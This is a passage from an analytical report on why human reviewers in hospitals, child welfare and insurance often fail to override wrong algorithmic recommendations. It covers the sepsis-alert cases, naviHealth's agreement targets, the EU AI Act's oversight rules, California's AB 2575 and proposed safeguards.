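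UC Davis gave the Journal a different account of its rules, saying that it recommends protocols such as a blood test after a sepsis alert but does not require them. It said that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgment and contact the doctor, and that nobody faces discipline for overriding an algorithm unless the decision is "blatantly against standards of care".

Both accounts may be sincere. A hospital can regard a protocol as advice while its nurses regard it as an order, and nurses act on what they believe the rule is. The exception for blatant breaches could also worry a nurse who has to guess, mid-shift, how a manager will later see her decision. Even in the hospital's version, a nurse who disagrees is supposed to call a doctor.

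The blood draw may have been justified despite the negative result, because a test that will probably find nothing can still be worth doing when missing a case of sepsis could be fatal. But Beebe's account shows how unevenly the consequences of a mistake can fall. Following a wrong alert would mostly hurt the patient, whereas if she overrode a correct one, she expected to be in trouble as well.

Beebe is also a union representative for the California Nurses Association. The association is part of National Nurses United, which Mills Rodrigo describes in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* as more critical of AI than other American unions. Beebe is not a neutral witness, and her experience may not be typical. That doesn't make her account false, and a union representative may feel freer than other nurses to talk to a reporter.

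In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the system, 31% said they were not allowed to, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. About 160 therefore thought they could not override it on their own authority. The question covered staffing as well as patient care, so some of them may have been thinking of a rota rather than a treatment. The nurses may also have misunderstood their employers' rules, since UC Davis disputed Beebe's understanding of its rules.

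A nurse who is free to disagree with an alert may still have to evaluate it first. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that decisions remain with its care teams and that it tests and monitors the systems.

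When UC Davis planned to introduce the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, Beebe had a more formal way to object because her union's contract allowed her to request a discussion with hospital leaders before the rollout. She asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly nurses had to respond to its alerts. She felt that leaders saw the nurses who raised questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. It isn't clear whether the nurses' doubts influenced the decision.

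*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes a nurse, "Susan", who spends a week looking for a staff member with the power to override the AI scheduling system, then works the shift she had asked not to work. Courage or tact would not have helped her, because she could find no one to object to. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story can't establish how often this happens or whether all of it has ever happened in one hospital.

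Wells and Park drew their inventory of AI tools partly from focus groups with nurses. They also write that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for a tool's errors. They cite the National Nurses United survey and a Scientific American article for this claim, so it is not entirely independent of the survey. A nurse without that guidance can't tell whether overriding the tool or following it is safer for her career.

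Some nurses follow a wrong alert without feeling any pressure. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations, which is automation bias. Other clinicians warned that nurses who are penalised for overriding a system will start to rely on it more. If so, a hospital's nurses could at first keep quiet about their doubts and eventually stop having them.

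AI could also help pass on a nurse's suspicion. A tool called Concern, in use at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, estimates a patient's risk from how often nurses check on them and from notes such as "seems off". Early results suggest that it warns of deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. A nurse who is too unsure or too intimidated to phone a doctor may still check on the patient more often, so in principle the tool could flag the patient even if the nurse never voices the concern.

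### Carrying an AI's warning up to a doctor

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses had to pass an AI's warnings on to doctors who outranked them. The system, Sepsis Watch, was introduced in November 2018 and calculates the sepsis risk of emergency patients every hour. A rapid response nurse monitors the scores and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the original rules, under which the nurse had to call about every patient the system classed as septic or at high risk, and could not diagnose or treat sepsis independently. The doctor could reject a warning without anyone's approval.

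Most of the high-risk warnings were false alarms. At the threshold Duke chose, the system had a positive predictive value of 20%, meaning that only one in five of the patients it flagged was a true case. This can be a sensible trade-off for a disease that kills quickly, but it puts the nurse in an awkward position. If the cases are unrelated, the chance that a nurse's first five calls are all false alarms is

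0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

or about one in three. A doctor could easily form an opinion of the system, and of the nurse who keeps calling, before it has been right once.

The arrangement also reversed the usual chain of command. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023), one nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me? We are going to call ED attendings?" The nurses and the emergency doctors worked in different parts of the hospital and often had never met.

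In a report for the research institute Data & Society, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied how the nurses coped. The nurses discussed several patients in one call and timed it for when doctors were less busy. They also asked how the doctors were, partly to gauge their mood. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because the nurses had to mend working relationships that the new system had disrupted.

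Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. One nurse described a typical call, in which she or he would greet the doctor, go through what the doctor had already ordered, and then ask, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The nurse mentioned the orders to show that this was "not like, a cold call". But the nurse still phrased the warning as a question, much as the obstetrics residents described earlier softened their objections.

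One nurse let the matter drop if the doctor was not worried: "I don't try to argue with them. They are the physician." The nurse explained that the doctor knew the patient, while the nurse was looking at a computer screen. This is a good reason to defer, especially when four out of five warnings are false. Another nurse gave a more social reason, saying that telling a doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well" because the doctors didn't know the nurses or really understand what they did. This nurse thought it would be different if the doctors and nurses worked in the same place.

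Hierarchy pressured a nurse in Nevada to act on an alert, whereas at Duke it made alerts easier to dismiss. Dismissing an alert protects patients from unnecessary treatment when the system is wrong. But if the system is right and the doctor isn't worried, a correct warning is ignored when the nurse won't argue.

Sandhu and colleagues found that some nurses also delayed calling, often until more results had appeared in the record. These nurses felt uncomfortable assessing patients with so little information. They may have waited out of caution, or because they wanted a stronger case before disturbing a senior doctor. Either way, the delay used up some of the time that an early warning was supposed to save.

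The doctors felt some pressure too. At first, some asked whether the calls were about a lawsuit, and worried about being sued for malpractice if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. One doctor imagined "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down, and thought this was partly good because it made the doctor more vigilant. Doctors could easily reject a warning, but another person knew about it and the app recorded the outcome.

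Another doctor complained that every call was disruptive, and that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later about an infection the doctor was already considering. Duke later stopped requiring nurses to call if the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This gave nurses a little authority to filter the warnings and presumably made the remaining calls more welcome.

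Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had "dramatically improved" care. In *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of their report, Royer (2020) notes that they wondered whether the improvement came from the nurses' calls, which kept sepsis on doctors' minds, rather than from the AI. Duke could have investigated this by having nurses make the same number of calls about patients chosen by a simpler score.

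The evidence from Duke comes mostly from people with a stake in the project. Sendak and colleagues helped build the system. Department leaders invited the 15 clinicians whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed, and four of those clinicians had helped develop the system. Elish's research is somewhat more independent because she had separate funding. People who liked the project may have been more willing to talk about it, so the interviews could understate how unpleasant some of the calls were.

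### Risk scores on a child welfare hotline

The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a screening tool that gives each report of possible abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects long-term risk, such as the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. A call screener then recommends whether the county should investigate. Screeners can disagree with most scores, but the very highest lead by default to an investigation that only a supervisor can waive.

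Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed call screeners and supervisors at a county agency that used an AI tool. They found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how much workers relied on the tool, and workers described pressure over disagreeing with its scores. Influences unrelated to pressure included information workers had about a family that the tool lacked, and their beliefs about what the tool could do.

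Workers also knew that the tool predicted something different from what they were trying to decide. A screener may want to know whether a child is safe tonight, while the score predicts outcomes much further ahead. The screener's judgment and the score can differ without either being wrong, so a screener who rejects a score has not necessarily found an error.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real errors in the scores shown to screeners. A technical fault had caused the county's tool to miscalculate some scores. The researchers worked out what those scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done.

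De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval. If screeners had simply followed the display, they would have recommended investigating reports with a displayed score of 18 equally often, whether the correct score was 18 or 8. They must have been using other information, such as what the caller had told them or what they found in the family's records.

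This is encouraging, but "wrong" here means different from what the tool would have calculated without the fault, so the comparison can't show which children were in danger. Some of the faulty scores may also have been easy to doubt because they clashed so clearly with the report, and smaller errors could be harder to resist.

The two studies are compatible. Suppose screeners would reject 60 out of 100 wrong scores without pressure from the organisation, but only 45 with it. Researchers who studied the records would find that screeners often reject wrong scores, and researchers who interviewed the screeners would hear about the pressure. Neither group would learn that the pressure had let 15 more errors through. To measure that effect, the county would need to compare screeners who faced different amounts of pressure over similar reports.

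The screeners who rejected wrong scores, like Hart and the doctors in the simulated intensive-care study, had information that did not come from the AI. Hart had seen the catheter, and the doctors had chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's. The Duke nurses had the patient's record but had not seen the patient, so they had less evidence to argue from.

### Targets tied to an algorithm's prediction

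NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group, reportedly judged its staff partly on whether they agreed with an algorithm. The company managed nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need to stay.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT investigated how the company used these estimates. Their first article described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Records obtained by STAT show that two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate and asserted that she had recovered enough to no longer qualify. A doctor had reviewed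 the case, but the records don't show how closely.

According to Ars Technica, which described documents obtained by STAT, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. In 2023, it narrowed the target to 1%. Case managers who missed it could be disciplined or fired. One of them, Lynch, said the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

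For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about four. Few discharges are that precise, so the target makes more sense as an average over many patients. Even then, chance alone could cause a case manager to miss it. Suppose that the algorithm is right on average, that predicted stays average 17 days, and that the time patients really need typically differs from the prediction by about 5 days in either direction (a standard deviation of 5). The average for 20 patients would then typically differ from the prediction by

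5 ÷ √20 = 1.1 days

A 1% target allows only 0.17 days. A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would exceed that about 44% of the time, or about 32% of the time with a 3% target. To meet either target reliably, the case manager would have to end some stays too early, even though the algorithm in this example is unbiased.

Employees sometimes argued that a patient needed more time, but the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to STAT's reporters, as cited in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). In these cases, staff noticed and raised the problem, but the check failed at the last of the four steps, when someone with the power to act had to heed them.

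The doctors may have believed the algorithm or may have been under pressure themselves. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* quotes STAT's finding that the company pressured its medical staff to cut off payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm. On the podcast An Arm and a Leg, Herman said some employees had described having to listen to an algorithm as a "moral crisis", which people who trusted the algorithm would be unlikely to say.

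UnitedHealth disputes this account. Its subsidiary Optum Health told Ars Technica that naviHealth's tool does not make coverage decisions and serves as a guide to the care a patient may need. That could be true of the company's formal rules, but the tool still has a large influence on decisions if the people making them can lose their jobs for departing too often from its predictions.

The families of two patients who had died filed a proposed class action in November 2023. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al Complaint* (2023) alleges that the defendants "intentionally limit their employees' discretion" through the targets. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. The judge did not decide whether the allegations about the targets were true.

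### Pressure, targets and missing authority

These cases differ in who could change the outcome and in what it cost someone to disagree:

| Person who disagrees | Who can override | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada nurse | A doctor, though the nurse can refuse to act | An argument with the charge nurse |
| California nurse | A doctor, by her account; nurses too, according to the hospital | Possible discipline, by her account |
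| Duke doctor | The doctor alone | Some worry about being sued |
| Allegheny call screener | The screener, or a supervisor for the highest scores | Pressure from the organisation |
| naviHealth case manager | A physician reviewer | A missed target and possibly the job |

A target adds a cost that the earlier inequality for when a reviewer objects left out. Call it T, the penalty for departing from the recommendation. The reviewer pays it whenever the objection succeeds, even if the objection was right. A reviewer then objects if

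p × h × V > S + h × T + (1 − p) × W

In the earlier example of a friendlier office, S was 1, W was 10, h was 50% and V was 100, and a reviewer spoke up if at least 18% sure of an error. If T, the penalty for getting the error corrected, is 60, the reviewer has to be 68% sure. If T is 100, even a reviewer who is certain keeps quiet, because the penalty cancels out everything the reviewer would gain. A manager who listens to every objection can't fix this, because raising h also makes the penalty more likely.

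A reviewer's lack of authority affects h. If nobody within reach can change the outcome, as with Susan's schedule, h is zero and objecting achieves nothing. If a doctor or supervisor can approve an override, h depends on whether that person is available and willing to listen, and the reviewer also has to put up with the discomfort of asking.

The obstacles can reinforce each other. A manager who has to meet a target may pressure staff in person, and staff may then blame the manager rather than the target. Robodebt's staff, described earlier, also had targets, but theirs rewarded processing cases quickly. A careful reviewer could in principle meet that kind of target by working faster, but could meet a target for agreement only by agreeing.

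An employer could test which obstacle matters most by removing a different one for each of three randomly chosen groups of staff. One group could send objections to a reviewer outside their team, another could work without a target, and the third could override the AI without approval. If overrides rose only in the group without a target, more polite managers would probably not help much. The employer would also have to check whether the extra overrides were correct. Legal protection for people who override a system might also help, mainly those who fear discipline.

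### What interviews, logs and lawsuits can establish

Interviews are the best way to learn why someone followed a recommendation and what they thought would happen if they didn't. They are much less reliable for learning what the rules were or how often something happened. Beebe and UC Davis disagreed about whether nurses had to follow a sepsis protocol, and a reader can't settle that without seeing the hospital's written policy and disciplinary records.

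The same few people can also appear in several publications. Beebe appears in both the Wall Street Journal and Scientific American, and Wells and Park cite Scientific American. Most of what is publicly known about naviHealth's targets comes from a single investigation by STAT. Ars Technica, KFF Health News and the Association of Health Care Journalists all relied on its reporting, and the Lokken complaint cites it. STAT's evidence is stronger than employees' memories alone because it had internal documents as well as interviews.

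Logs record what people did, including people who would never talk to a reporter, but they can be hard to interpret, even on simple points. Before Sepsis Watch, Duke had another warning system that staff found exhausting. Sendak and colleagues write that clinicians cancelled 86% of its notifications, while *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports that nurses dismissed 63.4% of its alerts. The two figures may count different alerts or different responses. It is also impossible to tell from either figure how many dismissals were correct, or whether a nurse dismissed an alert because it was wrong, because there had already been many that day, or because an earlier one had irritated a doctor.

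The Allegheny records were more informative because the technical fault created errors that researchers could identify afterwards. Where there is no such fault, employers can have experts re-examine a random sample of past decisions without seeing the AI's recommendations, then check how often staff followed recommendations that the experts thought were wrong. This still wouldn't show why staff followed them, so it would work best alongside confidential interviews about the same decisions.

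Unlike researchers or journalists, a court hearing a lawsuit can order a company to hand over internal messages, targets and performance reviews, and can question managers under oath. But a complaint is one side's account, and the people who sue usually believe they were harmed. Many cases also settle before a court decides what happened, which can keep the most useful documents from the public.

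NaviHealth's move from a 3% target to a 1% target could provide a good test of the target's effect if the company's records became public. If stays moved closer to the algorithm's predictions soon after the change, while the patients and the algorithm stayed much the same, the target was probably affecting decisions. The records would also need to show what happened to patients afterwards, such as falls at home and returns to hospital, because shorter stays are harmful only if patients still needed the care.

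## What this means for rules that rely on human oversight

A law can easily require an AI system to have an override button, but it is much harder for a law to make a reviewer willing to press it while the manager who chose the system is watching. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, covers override controls in detail but hardly addresses pressure from managers.

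### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. An employer can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. According to draft guidelines from the European Commission, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

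Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires systems that people can oversee effectively while they are running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
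- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy".

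These articles deal mostly with whether a reviewer looks, notices and has the power to change the output, and much less with the remaining step in a check, whether the reviewer will dare to object. Under these rules, advisers in the Polish job centres would have had an override function and a course on automation bias, but a manager could still have remarked that overrides attract questions. A lawyer could reasonably argue that an adviser who is afraid to override has neither real authority nor the "necessary support". But Article 26 doesn't spell this out, and an employer could just as easily take "support" to mean technical help.

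The duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little, even for reviewers who trust the system too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't control the reviewer's caseload or manager.

Both articles describe overseers as individuals, whereas hospitals often check decisions in teams. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works in the National Health Service in England and Wales. A named consultant is responsible for each patient, and senior doctors assess the juniors whose information they rely on. The difference in authority can discourage juniors from sharing opinions and even facts. A hospital could therefore give its consultants all the training and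 authority the Act requires and still miss a problem if the junior who saw it didn't mention it.

The Act requires a second reviewer in one situation, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, for instance by recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a wrong match in those settings could lead to an arrest. Requiring separate verification is helpful, since the nurses' compulsory double checks were rarely independent. But Article 14 doesn't require the two people to have different managers, and the earlier calculation showed how much less a second reviewer adds when both reviewers fear the same manager.

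Employers will also have to show that they comply. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams tend to treat an organisation chart as enough evidence of oversight. A chart might help an inspector identify which managers could put pressure on reviewers, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers check the AI's work.

### When the duties apply

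None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into certain regulated products.

Systems already on the market by those dates get a grace period, which lasts until their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore go on using a lending system first sold in early 2027 without meeting the new requirements. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply eventually even if their design stays the same.)

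The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, so they still have time to define "necessary support" to include a way to object without going through one's own manager.

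The Omnibus also rewrote the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems. Employers must help their staff develop AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that overseers be competent will take effect with the other high-risk duties.

### Protection for health staff who override an AI

California came close to protecting health workers who override an AI. The California Legislature's analysis of a bill called AB 2575, as amended in April 2026, describes three provisions that would have helped someone like Melissa Beebe, the nurse who expected trouble if she overrode a sepsis alert:

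- Staff would receive a notice that they could override a clinical decision support system when, in their judgment, this was right for the patient.
- An employer could not retaliate against a worker solely for overriding the system or for relying on it.
- A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

The California Legislature's bill *CA AB2575* would also bar the developer of one of these systems, or the hospital that deployed it, from arguing in its defense that a health worker had failed to override the system when a patient sues over harm from it. The union National Nurses United supported the bill partly because this would stop companies from "scapegoating" staff.

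Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were outside the office's expertise. His veto message did not discuss the provision on blame.

He has identified a real difficulty. Suppose a nurse overrides a correct alert, the patient gets worse, and the hospital disciplines the nurse. To decide whether this is retaliation, someone has to judge whether the override was a reasonable mistake or a careless one. A labour office can't easily do that, but the nursing board could assess the clinical decision and leave the labour office to examine the employer's motives.

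On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when they use decision support. A hospital that punished clinicians for reasonable overrides might be violating that duty. But as Nonalgorithmic points out, the law leaves open what happens when a clinician resists a system that the institution has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

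Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, including limits on using AI to fire people. The two vetoed bills would have protected health workers.

Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 state bills in the first half of the year, of which 29 became law.

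Some of the nursing bills deal with other problems. *Sorry AI, you can’t call yourself a nurse* (Nodell, 2026) explains that a Washington law reserves titles such as "registered nurse" for licensed humans. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026), which went to a committee in February, would put AI decision support under a registered nurse's control. Nurses could also be disciplined for breaking the bill's AI rules, so it could give them more control over AI while adding to their worries about discipline.

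Union contracts can also help. Beebe's contract allowed her to request a discussion with hospital leaders before they introduced a new device. That is a good time to question a product, but a nurse who gets a wrong alert during a shift needs a different kind of protection.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people often can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Requiring it, he argued, gives a false sense of security and lets agencies adopt flawed systems, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

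A made-up example shows how a reviewer who stops some errors could still leave people worse off. Suppose a system would make 100 harmful errors a year, and a regulator will approve it only if no more than 20 get through. The agency promises a human check, and the regulator assumes that it will stop 90 errors. In fact the check stops 36, as in the office described at the start, so 64 people are harmed. Without the promised check, the regulator would have rejected the system and it would have harmed nobody. (The comparison is fair only if whatever the agency used instead made fewer than 64 errors.)

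The evidence supports part of Green's argument: reviewers miss errors, and some who notice them keep quiet. But it is too strong to say in general that people can't provide oversight, since the doctors in the simulated intensive-care ward stopped most unsafe recommendations, and Allegheny's call screeners often resisted scores that were wrong. Even if reviewers are capable of catching errors, oversight rules can create false security if nobody measures whether the check works.

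Researchers who defend human oversight mostly reply that it works under certain conditions, and that rules should require those conditions, not just a person's presence. Sterz and colleagues named four: power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that oversight is effective only if all four hold. On this view, oversight is ineffective if an employer provides excellent training and a working override button but leaves reviewers unwilling to use it.

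Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. They also recommend several layers of oversight. One person might correct individual outputs, another might look for patterns across many cases, and a compliance officer might enforce the rules. The person looking for patterns could notice that overrides had stopped in one office soon after a new manager arrived, a pattern that no single caseworker's decisions would show.

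Faas and colleagues held a design workshop with four groups of three people. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check everything, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clearer role, more insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, work that felt meaningful, and contact with other overseers. A design workshop can't show that meeting those wishes would help overseers catch more errors. Talking to other overseers could also make their judgments less independent unless they record their own verdicts first.

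Green and his critics agree more than they may seem to. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before they start. The researchers who list conditions would presumably welcome that evidence. Gaube and colleagues leave open the harder question of what should happen when an employer can't meet the conditions. If the employer may use the system anyway, Green's criticism still applies.

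### Seven ways to repair a check

Each of these safeguards helps with a different part of the check:

| Safeguard | Main step it helps | Tested with AI? | Tested elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgment first | Noticing | Partly | Yes |
| A reviewer outside the reporting line | Raising | No | Only parts of it |
| A callback rule for everyone | Raising | No | No |
| Planted errors | Measures the whole check | Yes, as a research method | Yes, in phishing drills |
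| Logs of override quality | Heeding | Partly, with past records | No |
| A leader who invites objections | Raising and heeding | No | Yes, with mixed results |
| Protection for mistaken overrides | Raising | No | No |

"No" means that none of the studies discussed so far tested the safeguard. Other trials may exist.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Writing an answer down first greatly reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. The intensive-care doctors also committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, but no doctors in that trial saw the AI's dose first, so we can't tell how much the order helped.

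Recording the reviewer's judgment could also make objecting easier. If the software compares the reviewer's answer with the AI's and automatically sends large differences to a third person, the reviewer doesn't have to start an argument. The reviewer's first answer would need to stay hidden from their manager, because otherwise a reviewer who knows what the manager wants may record that.

People may also cling to their first answer. Almog's freelancers did so when an evaluator could see them switch to the AI's answer, and this made them somewhat less accurate. An employer who treats every change of mind as a sign of weakness will lose the benefit of some of the AI's good advice.

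Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a related measure, requiring the reviewer to justify the decision in their own words. This takes longer than clicking "confirm", and a reviewer under pressure can still write a bland sentence that supports the manager's preferred answer.

### Someone else to tell

A reviewer outside the reporting line has less to fear from the manager who supports the system. Experiments on quality inspection give some support for hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second, but they did not vary who the inspectors reported to. The button for reporting phishing emails is a closer parallel, because it lets employees flag a suspicious message without telling the manager whose name is on it.

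The outsider will probably know less about the case and may raise more mistaken objections. A second opinion also takes time, which is tolerable for a job-training application but dangerous for a patient with sepsis. An employer could limit both problems by sending the outsider only disputed cases and a random sample of the rest. If the office handles 2,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, a 10% sample contains 200 files and about 10 errors. The sample would miss most of the errors, but it would give a rough idea of what the first reviewers are letting through.

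The outsider needs enough status for people to listen. Morgan and colleagues cite a report that some of the health service's digital specialists were on "administrative/clerical" pay scales and that few held senior posts. If a hospital asked such a specialist to question an AI's output, consultants might not take the objection seriously.

### Callback rules that apply to everyone

When employees call a manager only if a payment request looks suspicious, the manager knows from the call that they are suspicious. If everyone has to call about every payment above €10,000, including requests from the chief executive, the manager can't tell from the call what the employee thinks, and the employee can truthfully say "I have to ask everybody this."

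An employer could use the same idea for AI-made work. Before a team relies on any AI-assisted report, a colleague could pick three claims at random and ask the sender for the sources. Because the questions would be routine, they wouldn't imply that the sender had been lazy.

This follows from Brown and Levinson's account of politeness, and it fits the interviews in which people who kept strictly to password rules came across as paranoid. But none of the studies on fraud compared a universal rule with a voluntary one. A simple trial could have some departments call about every large request and others call only when in doubt.

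Exceptions are the main danger. If an executive can waive the call when a deal is urgent, an employee who calls anyway is showing distrust again, and fraudsters will claim that the deal is urgent. Applying the rule too widely is also a risk, because a callback for every €20 taxi receipt would probably become a formality, like the compulsory double checks that Westbrook's team observed.

### Planted errors and logs of override quality

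Planted errors can show whether a check needs fixing. Researchers used them in the AI experiments with programmers, teachers and doctors. An employer could do the same in live work, provided that someone removes each planted error before it affects anyone. The employer would still have to fix any check that failed.

A few planted errors are not enough to judge an individual reviewer. If a reviewer stops 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If they stop 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. Pooling the results for an office therefore makes more sense than ranking its staff. Even the pooled result may overstate how often reviewers stop real errors, because planting errors makes them more common and so easier to spot.

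Staff may also resent the tests. Punishing people for missing a planted error gives them a reason to object to testing altogether, so employers may get more cooperation if they use the results to fix workloads.

Logs of override quality show how reviewers' real decisions compare with those of experts who re-examine a sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendations. The sample has to include cases where reviewers accepted the AI's recommendation, since a list of overrides leaves out the errors that nobody overrode.

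Suppose Reviewer A overrides 30 recommendations, 25 of them wrong, and Reviewer B overrides 100, of which 40 were wrong. A is right more often, but B stops 15 more errors and makes 55 more unnecessary overrides. If an error that gets through does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary override, B's work is worth more:

A: 25 × 10 − 5 = 245

B: 40 × 10 − 60 = 340

If the two do equal harm, A comes out at 20 and B at −20. An employer who counts only overrides can't tell these situations apart. An employer who sets a target for agreement with the AI, as naviHealth reportedly did, would prefer A in both.

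De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of Allegheny County shows that past records can reveal whether staff resist wrong scores, but not that keeping those records improves decisions. Being watched made the freelancers in Almog's study use the AI less well, so it may be safest to have someone who doesn't decide on promotions keep the records.

### Leaders who ask for objections

Inviting people to speak up is the easiest of these measures. Encouragement worked far better than discouragement in the surgical simulation, but a friendlier manner made no clear difference in the anaesthesia experiments. None of these experiments involved an AI.

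A manager could invite reviewers to report errors by saying, "I chose this system, and I expect it to be wrong about one time in 20. I want to hear about it when it is." A reviewer who then finds an error is confirming what the manager said instead of contradicting it. The figure has to be accurate, though, because if the system is wrong only one time in 500, staff will either waste time looking for errors that aren't there or stop believing the manager.

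No law can make managers sincere when they ask for objections, and staff will notice what happens to the first person who objects. A manager who asks and then sighs at an objection may do more harm than one who never asked.

### Protecting people who turn out to be wrong

Protection that covers only correct overrides doesn't help much, because a reviewer can't be sure of being correct when the decision has to be made. In the earlier inequality for when a reviewer objects, protection from reprisal mainly lowers W, the added cost of objecting and being wrong. In the less friendly office, S was 5, W was 20, h was 50% and V was 100, and a reviewer had to be about 36% sure of an error before objecting. If protection reduced W to 5, the threshold would be

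(5 + 5) ÷ (0.5 × 100 + 5) = 0.18

or 18%, the same as in the friendlier office. Reviewers would start to voice suspicions that they currently keep to themselves. If those suspicions were right 27% of the time, which is halfway between the two thresholds, nearly three in four of the extra objections would be mistaken.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what an objection does. A mistaken objection could kill someone if it cancels a correct sepsis alert, but it wastes only a few minutes if it brings a doctor to the bedside for a second look. A law or hospital policy could therefore protect requests for a second look very broadly, and protect final overrides only when they were reasonable at the time. This would also partly address Newsom's objection to AB 2575, because fewer cases would require someone to judge clinical standards.

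Formal protection has limits. AB 2575 would have banned retaliation based "solely" on an override, so an employer could usually have avoided the ban by citing a second reason. The bill would also have done little about an awkward silence in the staff room or a manager who stops recommending someone for better shifts.

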